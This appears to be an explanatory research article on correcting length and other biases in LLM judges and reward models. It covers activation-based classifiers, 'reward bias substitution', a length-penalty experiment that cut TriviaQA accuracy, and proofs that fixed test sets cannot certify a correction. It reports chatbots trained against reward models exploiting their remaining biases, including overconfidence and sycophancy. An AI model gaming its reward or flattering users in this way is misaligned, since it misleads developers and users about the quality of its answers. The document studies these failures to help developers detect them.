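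The judges' activations nevertheless contained information about which answer was better. A small classifier trained on them matched the human labels on 84.6% of the same pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would match the labels on 79.9%, so Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled its training labels.

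Across four benchmarks, the classifier also did better than changing the prompt. Telling judges to ignore length and position raised their average agreement with people from 56.8% to 61.7%, while a classifier trained on 256 human labels reached 68.2%. But training on human labels brings any bias in them back into the correction. The gains were also concentrated on benchmarks where length alone predicted the label well. On HH-RLHF, where length did not predict the label, the classifier matched people 55.5% of the time, while simply averaging over both orders matched them 58.2% of the time.

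### How one bias can replace another

Correcting a judge is riskier when developers use the judge to train a model. After a correction removes the reward for length, training still rewards high scores, and the model may raise its score in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Suppose a reward model gives a chatbot one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence, though neither feature makes an answer better. A developer then removes the reward for length. The effect depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the chatbot's original answers. The table shows how many standard deviations training moves the average of each feature. It uses the formula for reward training with β = 1 and assumes that the features are jointly normal.

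| Correlation of length and confidence | Length, before correction | Length, after correction | Confidence, before correction | Confidence, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

When longer answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length holds confidence down. Removing that reward doubles the increase in confidence, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the correction affects only length. If they are positively correlated, it makes the chatbot less confident as well as less wordy.

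A negative correlation is plausible, because language models often write longer answers when they are unsure, adding qualifications and alternatives. Reward models can also score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Lamparth and colleagues trace this partly to annotators, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Correcting a judge for length could therefore increase the influence of its bias against hedging, which it also learned from people.

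Sycophancy may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a penalty for length could favour endorsement. This is only a correlation, though, and it disappeared when the researchers measured sycophancy by the models' separate one-word verdicts.

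### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then tested substitution in training. They trained a small Llama model to raise its score from one of the Skywork-V2 reward models. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each setting four times and tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with written answers. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

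| | Original model | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have thought the correction worked. But with the larger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than with no penalty, and the model became slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

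Since training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, the penalty probably caused the damage. The 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

The explanation is less certain. The model became more overconfident mostly because it got more answers wrong, not because its stated confidence rose much. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence drove the change, nor did they count refusals. A probability stated in a quiz also differs from the confident tone of an ordinary answer, which is what the reward model scored during training. The penalty may instead have made the model worse at recalling or writing out facts, which would be overcorrection rather than substitution.

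### Corrections that pass the wrong test

A correction can also appear to work because the bias is measured on the wrong set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that estimates the typical score for answers of each length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models and had each pick the best of 64 answers to every question.

The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval questions. But a reward model that selects answers only compares answers to the same question. Within questions, the average correlation was slightly stronger after the correction, at 0.116 compared with 0.103, and four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. On maths questions, this correlation also grew stronger, but longer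 answers tended to score higher. The pooled figure had mixed length preferences among answers to the same question with differences between questions, some of which need longer answers.

The practical effect was usually small. The answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it in 48% to 51% of comparisons, depending on the reward model. One reward model's accuracy on maths fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

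Another method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, much as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with judges. It weakened the preference for length among answers to the same AlpacaEval question in all five reward models, and improved the chosen answers for four. For the fifth, the corrected choices won only 46% of comparisons. Fein and Lamparth helped develop this method, so an independent test would be useful. Neither retest measured whether another bias had grown.

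That omission is common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly, though some may well have done so. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests. Another 12 found that the optimised model had improved, but did not report what happened to a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the optimised model improved, and none of the 30 measured its confidence.

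### Why a fixed test cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better test set, with more biases and more carefully checked answers, can't be enough if the test only scores a fixed set of answers. Even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, four outcomes can produce identical results: a clean improvement, an improvement that also changes another bias, a substitution that leaves quality the same or worse, and an overcorrection that lowers quality without affecting other biases.

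The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and varies only the chatbot that a developer will train. The test scores don't depend on the chatbot, so they don't change. But longer answers may tend to be worse from one chatbot and better from another, in which case removing the reward for length would help the first and harm the second. Likewise, in the example of length and confidence, a developer can't tell from the reward model alone which row of the table applies.

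Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a decrease. In the cases they use for the proof, the second feature falls whenever it changes. The result still holds, because reversing the sign of a correlation makes the feature rise and leaves the rest of the argument intact. But because the definition includes decreases, some outcomes they label as contaminated would be welcome in practice.

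The proof also depends on the test answers being unlike the chatbot's own. If the test set comes from the chatbot and the developer knows how strongly training will push for reward, the developer can predict what training will do by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. This works badly if training leads the chatbot to answers it rarely gave before.

Fixed tests can still be informative, though not conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning.

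A developer can test a correction by optimising one copy of a chatbot with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then comparing their answers. Best-of-N selection or a short training run is enough for a first check. The developer needs to measure how quality and each other bias of concern change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements distinguish the four outcomes, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with chatbots from two different model families.

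If quality falls, the developer can also try removing only part of the reward for length. Better results from a half-strength correction would suggest that the full correction went too far. If no partial correction helps, length probably gave the judge useful information, such as how much detail an answer contained.

Someone still has to measure quality, and annotators who prefer confident answers could make a harmful substitution look like an improvement. The results also cover only the biases that the developer thought to measure.

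Cleaning the labels instead of correcting the judge doesn't prevent substitution either, because a chatbot trained on the cleaned labels can still exploit any other biases in them. Corrections to the data can also go too far, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining may have done for structure and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues report that in work by Bu and colleagues (2025), balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

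### Judges used only for grading

When a judge only grades finished answers, no chatbot is learning to exploit it, so this kind of substitution can't occur. Subtracting a bonus for length leaves the judge's bonus for confidence unchanged. A fixed test therefore predicts the corrected judge's behavior fairly well, provided that the test answers resemble the ones it will grade.

Correcting one bias can let another decide more of the verdicts. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is correct, and gives a bonus of 1 to the longer answer and 0.6 to the more confident one. A long, careful, correct answer beats a short, confident, wrong one by 0.4. Without the length bonus, the wrong answer wins by 0.6. Averaging over both answer orders had a similar effect on LLMBar.

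Grading can also be a form of optimisation. A developer who has a judge compare 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the winner is doing best-of-N selection with whole models instead of single answers. The optimisation pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but it can still favour the version that benefits most from the judge's remaining biases. The developer should therefore check the winner's answers for confidence and flattery before attributing its score to quality.
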